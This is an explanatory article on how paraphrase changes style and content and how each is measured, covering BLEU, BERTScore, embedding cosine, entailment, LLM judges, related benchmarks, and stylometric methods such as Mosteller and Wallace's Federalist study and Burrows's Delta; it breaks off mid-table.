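# Style and content in paraphrased text: what rewording changes, what it keeps, and how each is measured

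## What a paraphrase is, and how style differs from content

A paraphrase is a rewrite intended to keep the meaning of a text while changing its wording or sentence structure. Students paraphrase their sources, journalists paraphrase press releases, and people paraphrase each other to check that they have understood. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do much of this work too. Researchers usually separate a text's content from its style. Content is the text's claims and facts and the relations between them. Style is the writer's recurring choices among ways of saying roughly the same thing, such as whether to write "fix" or "repair", use a contraction or the full form, or write one long sentence or two short ones. An ideal paraphrase keeps the content the same, whether or not the style changes.

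Several groups have practical reasons to distinguish style from content. Plagiarism examiners look for the same content in different wording, which is hard to spot by eye. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) reports a human baseline of 78.4% accuracy on plagiarism cases from Wikipedia, against 89.6% for language models trained on types of paraphrase. Forensic linguists look for writing habits that persist when the same person writes about something else. A whistleblower who wants anonymity needs to convey the facts without those habits. Other people want to keep their own voice when a machine helps them draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues studied 81 people who edited LLM drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters to match their personal style.

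### Three sentences about a bridge

Suppose a resident complains about a bridge, and two other people each produce a version of the complaint.

- Original: "Honestly, I can't see why the council didn't just fix the bridge in March, when it'd have cost £40,000."
- Rewrite A: "It is unclear why the council failed to repair the bridge in March, when the cost would have been £40,000."
- Near-copy B: "Honestly, I can't see why the council didn't just fix the bridge in May, when it'd have cost £40,000."

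Rewrite A keeps the facts that there was no repair in March and that the price at the time was £40,000. It loses much of the style, including three contractions, the opening "Honestly, I" and the impatient "just". Near-copy B sounds exactly like the resident but gives the wrong month, so anyone who used it to check the council's accounts would look in the wrong place.

Shared wording doesn't reliably show whether two sentences mean the same thing. B has 18 of the original's 19 words, and A has only 11. In a more extreme example from Wahle, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but have no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do", however, reverses the advice.

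### Why exact sameness of meaning is rare

One strict test of whether two sentences have the same meaning comes from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society, and checks whether they are true in exactly the same situations. If they are, they have the same "referential meaning", a term that Wegmann (2025) uses interchangeably with "content" in *Say the Same but Differently*.

Wegmann also shows how much sentences that pass the truth test can differ. The Dutch words "Utrechter" and "Utrechtenaar" both refer to an inhabitant of Utrecht, and the translation program DeepL translates both as "Utrecht resident". But after a wave of sodomy trials that began in 1730, "Utrechtenaar" became a derogatory word for a gay man. A newspaper proposed "Utrechter" in 1947 to avoid the problem, and the local queer community has recently tried to reclaim the older word. A speaker who uses it today may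 be conveying something that the truth test doesn't measure. Some linguists go further and hold that any two forms differ in meaning, which would make exact paraphrase impossible. Wegmann takes the objection seriously but keeps the distinction, because a search engine has to treat the two words alike, while a good translator sometimes has to treat them differently.

Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, deal with the problem by loosening the definition. They argue that strict paraphrase belongs to logic and that linguists actually study "quasi-paraphrase", which means sentences or phrases that express approximately the same meaning in different words. They accept "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as a pair, although the speaker's attitude to the buses clearly differs between the two. They list 25 kinds of word-level change that produce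 quasi-paraphrases, and they tested the list in two ways.

First they took 30 sentence pairs from each of two published paraphrase collections and labelled every changed phrase, and all of the phrases fitted the list. Synonyms and function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "the") accounted for 74% of the changes in a collection of parallel translations and 49% in a collection from Microsoft. Another 32% of the changes in the Microsoft collection depended on outside knowledge, as when "the government" becomes "Bush". Then they applied each kind of change to sample sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 95% of the synonym swaps, 85% of the switches between active and passive, and 30% of the swaps between a machine and its operator ("the pilot took off", "the plane took off"). Each acceptance rate is based on about ten sentence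 pairs, so the ranking is rough.

Under this looser standard, even sentences that report different facts can count as paraphrases. Bhagat and Hovy's list pairs "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube", and the annotators accepted 70% of the changes of that kind. The pair may be close enough for a program that gathers news stories about the same deal, but swapping one for the other would be a serious error for a shareholder. Bhagat and Hovy expect the useful kinds of paraphrase to depend on the application. That seems right, and it means nobody can judge whether a rewrite is faithful without first deciding which differences matter.

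### The operations of paraphrase

Bhagat and Hovy sort changes by the words involved, so their list has no separate entry for larger rearrangements such as splitting a sentence. A coarser list covers both word changes and larger rearrangements. Its examples start from the sentence "The council repaired the bridge in March."

- Synonym replacement: "The council fixed the bridge in March."
- Change of grammatical construction: "The bridge was repaired by the council in March." Turning the verb into a noun also counts: "The council carried out repairs to the bridge in March."
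- Reordering: "In March the council repaired the bridge."
- Splitting: "The council repaired the bridge. It did the work in March." Merging is the same step backwards.
- Adding material: "The council finally repaired the bridge in March."
- Dropping material: "The council repaired the bridge."

Adding and dropping are the operations that most obviously change the facts. "Finally" adds a complaint about delay that was not in the starting sentence, and the last version omits the date. The other operations are less risky, though a synonym can still be wrong for its context. In Wahle's example, "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about tying up a boat.

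Real rewrites combine several operations. Rewrite A replaces "fix" with "repair", turns the verb "cost" into a noun, and drops "Honestly" and "just". It also changes "didn't" to "failed to", which carries a mild reproach. The "just" in the original carried one too, so the overall level of reproach may be about the same.

### Two views of style

Defining style as recurring choice has a long history in literary study. Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short, whom Hardie and van Dorst quote, describe a writer's style as preferences among the options the language allows. Scholars agree less about whose preferences count and what to exclude before calling the rest style.

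On one view, style belongs to the individual. Baumler and colleagues take this view from the linguists David Crystal and Derek Davy, who wrote that style includes "the occasional linguistic idiosyncrasies which characterize an individual's uniqueness". Forensic linguists use a related term, idiolect, for one person's version of a language. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) describes an idiolect as acquired through a person's history of language use rather than chosen, and as fairly stable across topics and settings.

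The individual view of style is a fair reading of one sentence by Crystal and Davy, and it is useful for authorship questions, but it is not their whole position. The opening chapter of their *Investigating English Style* is about how much each speaker varies, using one kind of English at home, another with friends and a third at work. Crystal's *Style* lists a single author's distinctive features as only one sense of the word, alongside the style of a literary group and the style of, say, business letters. Crystal's *New Perspectives for Language* calls it "rather misleading and back-to-front" to define the whole subject by the habits of particular authors.

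Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, instead distinguish register, genre and style. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, and its common features serve a function in that situation. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because people are talking to each other about their own lives, whereas a news reporter addresses nobody in particular and needs few of them. Genre concerns the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. Style, in a much narrower sense than the everyday one, is variation in common linguistic features that has no situational function and reflects the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period.

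The two views explain the bridge example differently. The original sounds like talk and Rewrite A sounds like a committee paper, so Biber and Conrad could attribute most of the difference to register. On the individual view, it depends on the resident. If they open emails, speeches and job applications with "Honestly, I", Rewrite A has erased a habit, but if they do so only when annoyed at the council, they were just using the language of complaint. We would need several texts by the same person, written in different situations, to tell which explanation is right.

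These views may also be closer than they look. The linguist Jack Grieve argued in 2023, as *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports, that authors are distinguishable because they write in subtly different registers. If Grieve is right, a researcher who removes all register variation to isolate an individual's style will also remove much of that style. In *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues adopt a broad working definition of style for computational research as distinctive patterns in the language of whatever is under study, whether a person, a group or a register. These patterns "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning". The wording is deliberately loose and fits how most measuring tools work.

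It is also an open question whether the lost "Honestly, I" was style or content, and how well Rewrite A scores as a paraphrase depends on the answer. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews, counts as style whatever a writer can alter "without fundamentally altering the core meaning", including a persuasive or critical tone. On that definition the phrase was style, and Rewrite A is a faithful paraphrase. The truth test suggests otherwise. If the council had published its reasons in minutes that the resident never read, "I can't see why" would be true as a report of one person's bafflement, but "It is unclear why" would be false. "Honestly" is harder to classify, because it adds no fact about the bridge but tells the reader how the resident feels about it.

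### Kinds of paraphraser

A paraphraser is the person, program or language model that produces a paraphrase. Different paraphrasers tend to use different operations. People can use all the operations, and can ask the author what an unclear phrase meant.

Some paraphrasing programs read and rewrite one sentence at a time. They can swap words and rebuild clauses, but they cannot merge neighbouring sentences or move a point from the end of a paragraph to the beginning, and they may misread an "it" that refers to something in the previous sentence. They keep the sentences in order, so much of the original structure remains. Whole-text models read and rewrite a paragraph or more at a time, which removes those limits but gives them more opportunity to leave something out.

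A prompted LLM is a general-purpose model that paraphrases when asked, and the result depends heavily on the request. "Fix the grammar" and "rewrite this like an encyclopedia" are both requests for a paraphrase. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to rewrite a social media joke in Wikipedia-style prose. In the joke, a graduate student on a video call with an advisor "feels like the victim of a home invasion". In the model's version, the student "experiences the interaction as an intrusion into his private living space". The rewrite describes the same situation, but it uses 25 words instead of 18 and loses the humor.

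### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To compare thousands of such pairs numerically, researchers can count features of the wording, as in stylometry, or use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands, that a trained model assigns to a text. The numbers work like map coordinates, placing texts the model treats as alike close together. An individual number need not correspond to anything a person could name.

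Which texts count as alike depends on how the embedding was trained. Developers train a semantic embedding to place texts with similar meanings close together. They most often train a style embedding on authorship, moving texts by the same person closer together and texts by different people farther apart. In *STEB*, a benchmark for style embeddings, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) caution that content and style are hard to separate and may overlap, so readers should not expect a semantic embedding to capture only meaning or a style embedding to capture only style.

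The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the first number of u by the first number of v, the second by the second, and so on, then adding the results. The bottom is the length of u times the length of v, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

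If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The angle between them is about 16 degrees.

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long. Embeddings at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0, and embeddings that point in opposite directions score −1.

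In the bridge example, an ideal semantic embedding would place Rewrite A closer to the original than Near-copy B, while an ideal style embedding would reverse that order. How high either score should be depends on the model. If a model gives unrelated texts a cosine of 0.90, a score of 0.96 is only 0.06 above that baseline and doesn't show that two texts are nearly identical.

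## Measuring whether the meaning survived

A good measure of meaning would give Rewrite A a high score and Near-copy B a lower one, since B has the wrong month. Several of the most widely used measures tend to do the opposite because their scores depend heavily on how many words the two texts share.

### Word overlap

For years the standard measure was BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed in 2002 to score machine translations. It calculates what proportion of the one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in a rewrite also occur in a reference text. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the result if the rewrite is shorter than the reference.

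Ignoring punctuation, Rewrite A shares 11 of its 20 single words with the reference, the resident's complaint, as well as 6 of its 19 word pairs, 4 of its 18 triples and 2 of its 17 four-word runs. That gives it a BLEU score of 0.26, compared with 0.85 for Near-copy B.

BLEU misses errors that change few words, such as a different number or a deleted "not", and it penalises good synonyms. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" as a match for "people like foreign cars". *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer* (Babakov, Dale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 papers on paraphrase and style transfer (rewriting a text in a different style) and found that overlap measures such as BLEU were still the most common choice.

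### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It takes two texts and works in four steps.

1. A language model such as BERT splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token an embedding. The embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" and next to "deposit".
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other.
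3. For each token it keeps only the best match in the other text.
4. It averages the best matches, once over the tokens of the original and once over the tokens of the rewrite.

If the original x has tokens xᵢ and the rewrite y has tokens yⱼ, the scores are:

Recall: R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision: P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. Recall falls when something in the original has no counterpart in the rewrite, and precision falls when the rewrite contains something new. In Rewrite A, "repair" should match "fix" well, a match that BLEU could not count. "Honestly" has no obvious counterpart, so it will lower recall.

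The weakness of this score is that it averages over words, so one wrong word barely lowers it. If the 18 unchanged words in Near-copy B each match at 1, and "May" matches "March" at 0.9 because both are months in the same slot, the score is 18.9/19, or about 0.995. In a 500-word text, the same error would lower the score by only 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that counts rare words more heavily, which helps when the altered word is rare.

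Raw BERTScores also bunch together in a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues computed the average score, b, of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled recall to (R − b)/(1 − b). They rescaled P and F the same way. Unrelated sentences then score about 0. Rescaling doesn't change the rankings, so if Near-copy B scored higher than Rewrite A before, it still does.

### Cosine similarity of semantic embeddings

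A semantic embedding model converts each text into a vector separately, and the similarity score is the cosine between the two vectors. This saves computation, because a search engine can embed a million documents once and compare each new query with the stored vectors. The drawback is that the original's vector is computed without reference to the rewrite, so it may leave out the detail that the rewrite changes.

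Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested how well embedding models distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases when the sentences in both kinds of pair share almost all their words. The pairs came from PAWS-X, and Deng matched the two groups for word overlap so that counting shared words would not help. The study reported AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair. Guessing gives 0.5. On English pairs, typical models reached 0.55 to 0.65, and the best of the 19 reached 0.70.

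Then Deng put both sentences into a language model together and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters or more, AUC rose to between 0.90 and 0.96. When Deng swapped the second sentence for an unrelated one, AUC fell back to about 0.5, so the classifier was using the relation between the two sentences rather than a cue in the format.

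Reading the texts together isn't enough by itself, since some models that do so but were trained to judge search relevance scored only 0.55 to 0.64. Training an embedding model directly on PAWS pairs raised its AUC to between 0.87 and 0.93, but the retrained models got worse at recognising duplicate questions from another collection. They had probably learned patterns specific to PAWS more than how to recognise sameness of meaning.

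A very high cosine also doesn't guarantee entailment, meaning that one text follows logically from the other. The 2026 paper *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* compared answers from four LLMs with reference summaries. It reports cosines of 99.1% to 99.5%, but a separate check found entailment in only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers. The paper interprets the high cosines as large-scale paraphrasing. A simpler explanation is that this embedding model scores almost any two texts of that kind near 99%, which would also explain why the four LLMs scored within half a point of each other.

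### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Natural language inference (NLI) models take two texts and output the probability that the first entails the second. The order matters because "The council repaired the bridge in March" entails "The council repaired the bridge", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one.

Babakov and colleagues explain why a paraphrase and its original must entail each other. If the original entails the paraphrase, the paraphrase has added nothing, and if the paraphrase entails the original, it has dropped nothing. An accurate summary adds nothing but leaves out details, so it would count as a paraphrase if we checked only whether the original entails it.

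There are several ways to combine the two probabilities. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) uses the geometric mean:

P(a ≡ b) = √( P(a ⇒ b) × P(b ⇒ a) )

A rewrite that drops a fact might get an entailment score of 0.98 from original to rewrite and 0.02 from rewrite to original. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.14, a clear failure, while the ordinary average is 0.50. Babakov and colleagues still used the ordinary average for their standard NLI models because it agreed best with human ratings in early trials. Human raters may penalize omissions less than a strict two-way entailment test does.

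Near-copy B should fail the entailment test in both directions, because a council that did nothing in March didn't necessarily do nothing in May, or the reverse. The result for Rewrite A is harder to predict, because a strict model could penalise the change to "It is unclear why", which most readers would accept. Entailment measures also miss differences that don't affect truth, so a version that turned the resident's irritation into sarcasm could pass. They depend on labelled training data and may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Babakov and colleagues warn.

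### Questions about single facts

Another approach is to test the facts one at a time. QuestEval, originally a tool for checking summaries, generates questions, has a model answer them from each text, and compares the answers.

For the bridge example, one question might be "In which month did the council fail to fix the bridge?" The original and Rewrite A give "March", but Near-copy B gives "May". Another might ask what the repair would have cost, and all three texts give £40,000. Rewrite A therefore scores 2 out of 2 and Near-copy B scores 1 out of 2. Unlike a single similarity score, the check also shows which fact is wrong.

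A question-based check misses any fact that no question covers. It is easy to write questions about names, dates and amounts, but harder to write one that catches the difference between "failed to repair" and "didn't fix". An automatic check can also go wrong because a question is badly formed, an answer is wrong, or the comparison treats two wordings of the same answer as different.

### Human and LLM judges

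Researchers test all other measures against human ratings. Raters typically see the original and the rewrite and score how much of the content survived, often from 1 to 5. They agree well but not perfectly. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025), three people rated each of 500 rewrites, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026), a study of ten languages, agreement on factual accuracy averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.65 in Korean to 0.98 in English.

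Raters can agree with each other and still miss important changes in meaning, especially if their standard is as loose as the one Bhagat and Hovy's annotators used.

An LLM judge gets the same instructions as a human rater and returns a score on the same scale. Unlike the other automatic measures, it can also be told what the rewrite was for. If it is told that the aim was a formal version, it has reason to ignore the loss of "Honestly" and still penalise "May".

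LLM judges can be stricter than people. In one sentence pair from *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), one version has "islamist identity" and the other "islamic identity". The human benchmark score is a perfect 5.0, but the LLM gave 4.5 because one word refers to a political ideology and the other to a religion. In a biomedical pair, it deducted a little because one sentence named a specific mutation, Kras G12D, and the other had only "Kras-driven". Both deductions are defensible, but they lower the LLM's measured agreement with the benchmark.

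*Brittlebench* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments of whether paraphrased test questions kept their meaning with the average of three human raters. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.68. GPT-4o then found five failures among 2,400 paraphrases. This suggests that nearly all of those paraphrases kept their meaning, but so few failures provide little evidence of how many subtle errors GPT-4o would catch in a worse batch.

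Using LLMs to judge paraphrases is awkward because paraphrasing the judge's own instructions can change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this effect and found no style of instruction that consistently improved agreement between models. To show that the reworded instructions kept their meaning, the paper cites an average embedding similarity of 0.93, above a common threshold of 0.80. Near-copy B might well clear that threshold too, so the study was right to add a human check of whether the instructions still set the same task.

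### Which measures agree with human ratings

Babakov and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, testing 57 measures on 19 datasets that people had rated. They scored each measure by rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure orders the pairs exactly as the raters do and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On paraphrase data, two-way entailment did best. Their own version, the Mutual Implication Score, averaged 0.61. It is an NLI model trained further on pairs of duplicate questions and applied to each pair in both orders. The extra training added little, since ordinary NLI models scored 0.59 and 0.60 when averaged over both directions.

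Entailment had no such lead on style transfer data, where the best measures in four families all scored 0.54 or 0.55. Babakov's results therefore support entailment as the best measure for plain paraphrase, but not for paraphrase that also changes the style.

Pauli and colleagues suspected that the usual test data makes a measure of wording look like a measure of meaning. In most collections of machine rewrites, the bad ones are also worded very differently from the source. To separate the two, they built a test set that gives each source sentence two rewrites, one that is heavily restyled but keeps the content and one that stays closer to the source but contains an error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faithful version says the two presidents "strengthen important ties over lunch", while the other says the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with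 the Brazilian first lady".

| Type of measure | Paraphrase data (Babakov and colleagues) | Ordinary style rewrites (Pauli and colleagues) | Hard cases (Pauli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.42 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Token embeddings, such as BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Cosine of text embeddings | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.61 | – | – |
| Question answering (QuestEval) | – | 0.41 | 0.21 |
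| LLM judge (Llama 3 70B) | – | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The paraphrase column gives the best measure of each type, and the other two columns give BLEU, BERTScore and the other named measures. The columns use different kinds of correlation, so figures can be compared only within a column.

On ordinary rewrites, BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than the LLM judge did. On the hard cases, the LLM judge improved, while BERTScore's correlation with human ratings almost vanished, cosine similarity was no better than chance, and BLEU had a slight negative correlation. QuestEval did poorly on both, so the idea of checking facts one by one is better than QuestEval's implementation of it.

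The hard cases were designed to make similarity measures fail, and GPT-4o-mini wrote 400 of the 500, so the figures don't show how often such errors occur in practice. The comparison also left out two-way entailment, the winner from 2022, so it doesn't show whether that measure would have done well on these cases. Deng's results suggest that measures that process both texts together are more likely to do so.

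The newest comparison, by Jangra and de Wynter, seems at first to contradict Pauli's. They tested 32 measures on rewrites by nine LLMs. For factual accuracy, embedding similarity and simple edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other) both had a rank correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.5 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers calibrated each measure by learning from human-rated examples how its scores map onto ratings, the simple measures were competitive with the best LLM judges on content.

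But most of these rewrites had no factual errors. In Bengali, Korean, French and English, 84% to 94% of them got the best possible rating on the content questions. The dataset also didn't pair faithful restylings with near-copies that had one wrong fact. The two studies are consistent if simple measures work when errors come with visible changes of wording and fail when the wording around an error stays close to the original. Someone checking a contract or a medical leaflet has to worry about the second kind of error.

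### The FOF-Bench experiment

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested the hidden kind on a much larger scale. FOF-Bench contains 83,263 triplets built from Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises. Each triplet has an original of about 116 words and two versions written by an LLM, Mistral Small. One is a restyled rewrite, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The other is a near-copy with a single change, such as a different name or number, a swap of cause and effect, or a new order of events. For example, the near-copy of one physics abstract replaces a magnesium surface with a beryllium one.

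Adeola set aside 8,327 triplets for testing, each made up of an original, an altered near-copy and a faithful rewrite. Adeola then used the embedding model F2LLM-v2-80M to measure the cosine similarity between each original and its two versions. The altered near-copy was closer to the original in 99.58% of cases. The mean similarity was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites.

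Adeola then retrained the model on 66,610 other triplets to reverse that ordering. For an original A with faithful rewrite P, the training minimised

L = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ_D exp(s(A, D)/τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity, τ is 0.05, and D runs over the faithful rewrite, the altered copy and the versions of other originals in the same batch. The loss is small when the faithful rewrite is much closer to the original than anything else is. Because τ is so small, modest gaps matter a great deal. At the untrained model's average scores, the altered copy carries about 27 times as much weight as the faithful rewrite.

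After retraining, mean similarity was 0.982 for the faithful rewrites and 0.950 for the altered copies, so the averages were now in the right order. The gap shifted in favor of the faithful rewrite in 98.5% of triplets, but the faithful rewrite scored higher than the altered copy in only 29.37%. The averages favored the faithful rewrites because a minority of altered copies scored much lower, while most scored slightly higher.

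The retraining also caused problems. The model now penalised omissions, and gave a low score to a football summary that experts had rated as perfectly consistent with its article. Correct names could also inflate its scores. A summary that mentioned the right Liverpool players and managers but included false claims about drug use scored 0.89, up from 0.41 before retraining.

The 99.58% figure comes from one small embedding model with 80 million parameters, and Adeola tested no others on the benchmark. No human checked the texts, so some "faithful" rewrites may contain mistakes and some alterations may have failed.

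Length is a more serious problem, because the experiment can't separate its effect from that of style. The faithful rewrites average 574 words, about five times as long as the originals, while the near-copies are the same length as the originals. The untrained model's preference for the near-copy grew as the rewrites got longer. It was still strong in the quarter of triplets with the least expansion, where the average gap was 0.12, but even those rewrites were up to three and a half times as long as the originals. About a sixth of the rewrites were also too long for the model, which cut off the end.

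A writer also probably can't expand a text to five times its length without adding content. One of Adeola's printed examples is a story about a woman who plays a phone game called Bubble Witch and gets birthday greetings in French and German. The "faithful" version adds that the game is popular, that she was pleasantly surprised and that the greetings were heartfelt. It also changes the greetings to mostly French and German. The near-copy changes only the game, to Candy Crush. If every factual change counts, the model's preference for the near-copy is not so obviously wrong.

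Larger models do better on an easier version of the task. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on embedding models with about 8 and 12 billion parameters. The models had to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor that reused most of its words. They were almost perfect when the distractor changed a named entity, which is much like changing magnesium to beryllium. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. So a failure rate near 100% is not typical of embedding models in general, but shared wording still misleads much larger ones.

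### Style in semantic embeddings

These results suggest that a semantic embedding responds to wording and style as well as to facts. If so, restyling a text should move its embedding even when no fact changes. *PTEB* (2025) offers some support. It used LLMs to paraphrase the texts in 20 standard test datasets, and the average performance of embedding models fell on 18 of them. Some of that drop may reflect changes in meaning, because human raters thought a fair number of the Hausa, Swahili and French paraphrases had drifted too far from the original.

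*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) looks at style more directly, using 1,248 texts and 13 embedding models. Stéphane Tufféry wrote 96 versions of one story about a Paris bus journey, each in a different style. The researchers added 96 passages each from novels by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, then had three LLMs rewrite every bus story in the style of each novelist. They measured how far each text's embedding lay from the centre of its group, and tested whether that distance varied with features such as sentence length, letter frequencies and the density of names.

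The links were present but weak. The strongest correlation for the human texts was 0.21, for the density of names in the Yourcenar passages, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variation. Subject matter could explain part of this correlation, since all the passages by each novelist come from a single book and share its characters and places. The LLM rewrites control for subject matter better because they all tell the bus story. The links were still present in those texts but weaker, with a top correlation of 0.18.

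That top figure is again for the density of names, which is arguably content, because a rewrite that adds a street or a person to the bus journey has added a fact. Letter frequencies are closer to pure style, and their correlations in the rewrites reached 0.14 for Céline and 0.12 for Yourcenar. These are associations between groups of texts, calculated after the researchers reduced embeddings of up to 1,536 numbers to two, so they don't show that a change of style caused any particular shift. The study suggests that style affects semantic embeddings, but the correlations are too small to determine how much of a drop in cosine similarity comes from style and how much from a changed fact.

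## Measuring style by counting features

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features. The researcher chooses the features and can see how much each one contributed to the result, whereas a drop in cosine similarity alone doesn't show what changed. The most useful features are often ones that readers barely notice, such as the choice between "on" and "upon" or "while" and "whilst". A writer may use a striking metaphor only once in an essay but makes these small choices repeatedly, so a researcher can compare their rates across texts on different subjects.

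### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison anonymously published essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians later disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) used word counts to investigate the question, and this became the founding study of modern stylometry.

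Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since an earlier count had found that their averages were 34.55 and 34.59 words. Words like "war" were risky because their rate depends on an essay's topic. Function words varied less from topic to topic. The word that best separated the two writers was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000.

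For each word, Mosteller and Wallace asked how much more likely the observed count would be if Madison had written the essay than if Hamilton had. In one of their illustrations, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.5 times. If the word occurs at random at those rates, the chance of finding it four times in a 2,000-word essay is 0.0016 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, so that count is about ten times as likely if Madison wrote the essay. Ratios for independent words multiply, so many modest ratios can produce enormous odds.

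The final analysis used 30 words and favored Madison for all 12 essays. After scaling the odds down for known sources of exaggeration, Mosteller and Wallace put the weakest case, No. 55, at 80 to 1 and the next weakest at 800 to 1. They were surprised that common words such as "to", "by" and "of" did better than rarer markers such as "whilst".

In a simpler analysis, they picked and weighted words using half of the known texts, then tested them on the other half. "Upon" separated the authors by 3.3 standard deviations in the first half and 3.8 in the second. A group of more meaningful words, including "innovation" and "vigor", fell from 2.7 to 0.9. These words had looked useful mainly because the researchers had picked them using those same essays.

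Even light editing can affect counts like these. The book edition that Mosteller and Wallace used had dropped one "upon" that was in the newspaper version of No. 58. Putting it back cut the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, to around four million to one. The same correction might have left the authorship of an essay with weaker evidence in doubt.

### What researchers count

Most stylometric features belong to one of these families.

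- **Function words**: the rates of words such as "the" and "but", which Gill and Swartz (2011) describe as indicators of a writer's unconscious preferences on any topic.
- **Character sequences**: runs of, say, three characters, including spaces and punctuation. They pick up word endings, spellings and contractions all at once.
- **Parts of speech**: a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then counts the labels or pairs of neighbouring labels.
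- **Punctuation**: the rates of commas, dashes, brackets and other marks.
- **Length**: the average length of sentences or words, and sometimes how much it varies.
- **Vocabulary richness**: how varied the writer's words are. The proportion of different words falls as a text gets longer, so researchers often use measures that are less sensitive to length. One is Yule's K, which rises when a writer repeats words more.
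- **Word categories**: LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that looks up each word in a dictionary and reports the percentage in categories such as first-person pronouns, negations and positive emotion. Some of its categories, such as family and money, follow the subject more than the style.

Writeprints, a widely used feature set, includes average word length, common three-letter sequences, pairs of part-of-speech labels and 512 function words, according to *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014).

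Small sets of features can work well under controlled conditions. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) reports an experiment by Baayen and colleagues in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics. The task was to tell two students apart, so guessing would be right half the time. Sixty function words gave 81.5% accuracy, and 50 function words plus eight punctuation marks gave 88.1%.

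Function words don't carry all of a writer's style, though. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models on texts by eight authors after replacing every content word with a placeholder. The models reliably learned the habits of only five of the eight. Content words also helped identify authors, perhaps because writers prefer different words, different subjects or both.

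### Burrows's Delta

Counts of individual words become more useful when a formula combines them into one distance between texts. The best-known formula is Delta, a three-step method that John Burrows introduced in the early 2000s.

1. Count the most frequent words in a collection of texts, and calculate each word's rate in each text.
2. Convert each rate to a z-score by subtracting the word's average rate in the collection and dividing by its standard deviation. A z-score of 2 means that the text uses the word two standard deviations more than average.
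3. For each word, take the absolute difference between the z-scores of the two texts, then average those differences.

For texts A and B and a list of n words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

This invented example uses three words, with rates per 1,000 words.

| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Rate in A | Rate in B | z-score of A | z-score of B | Difference |
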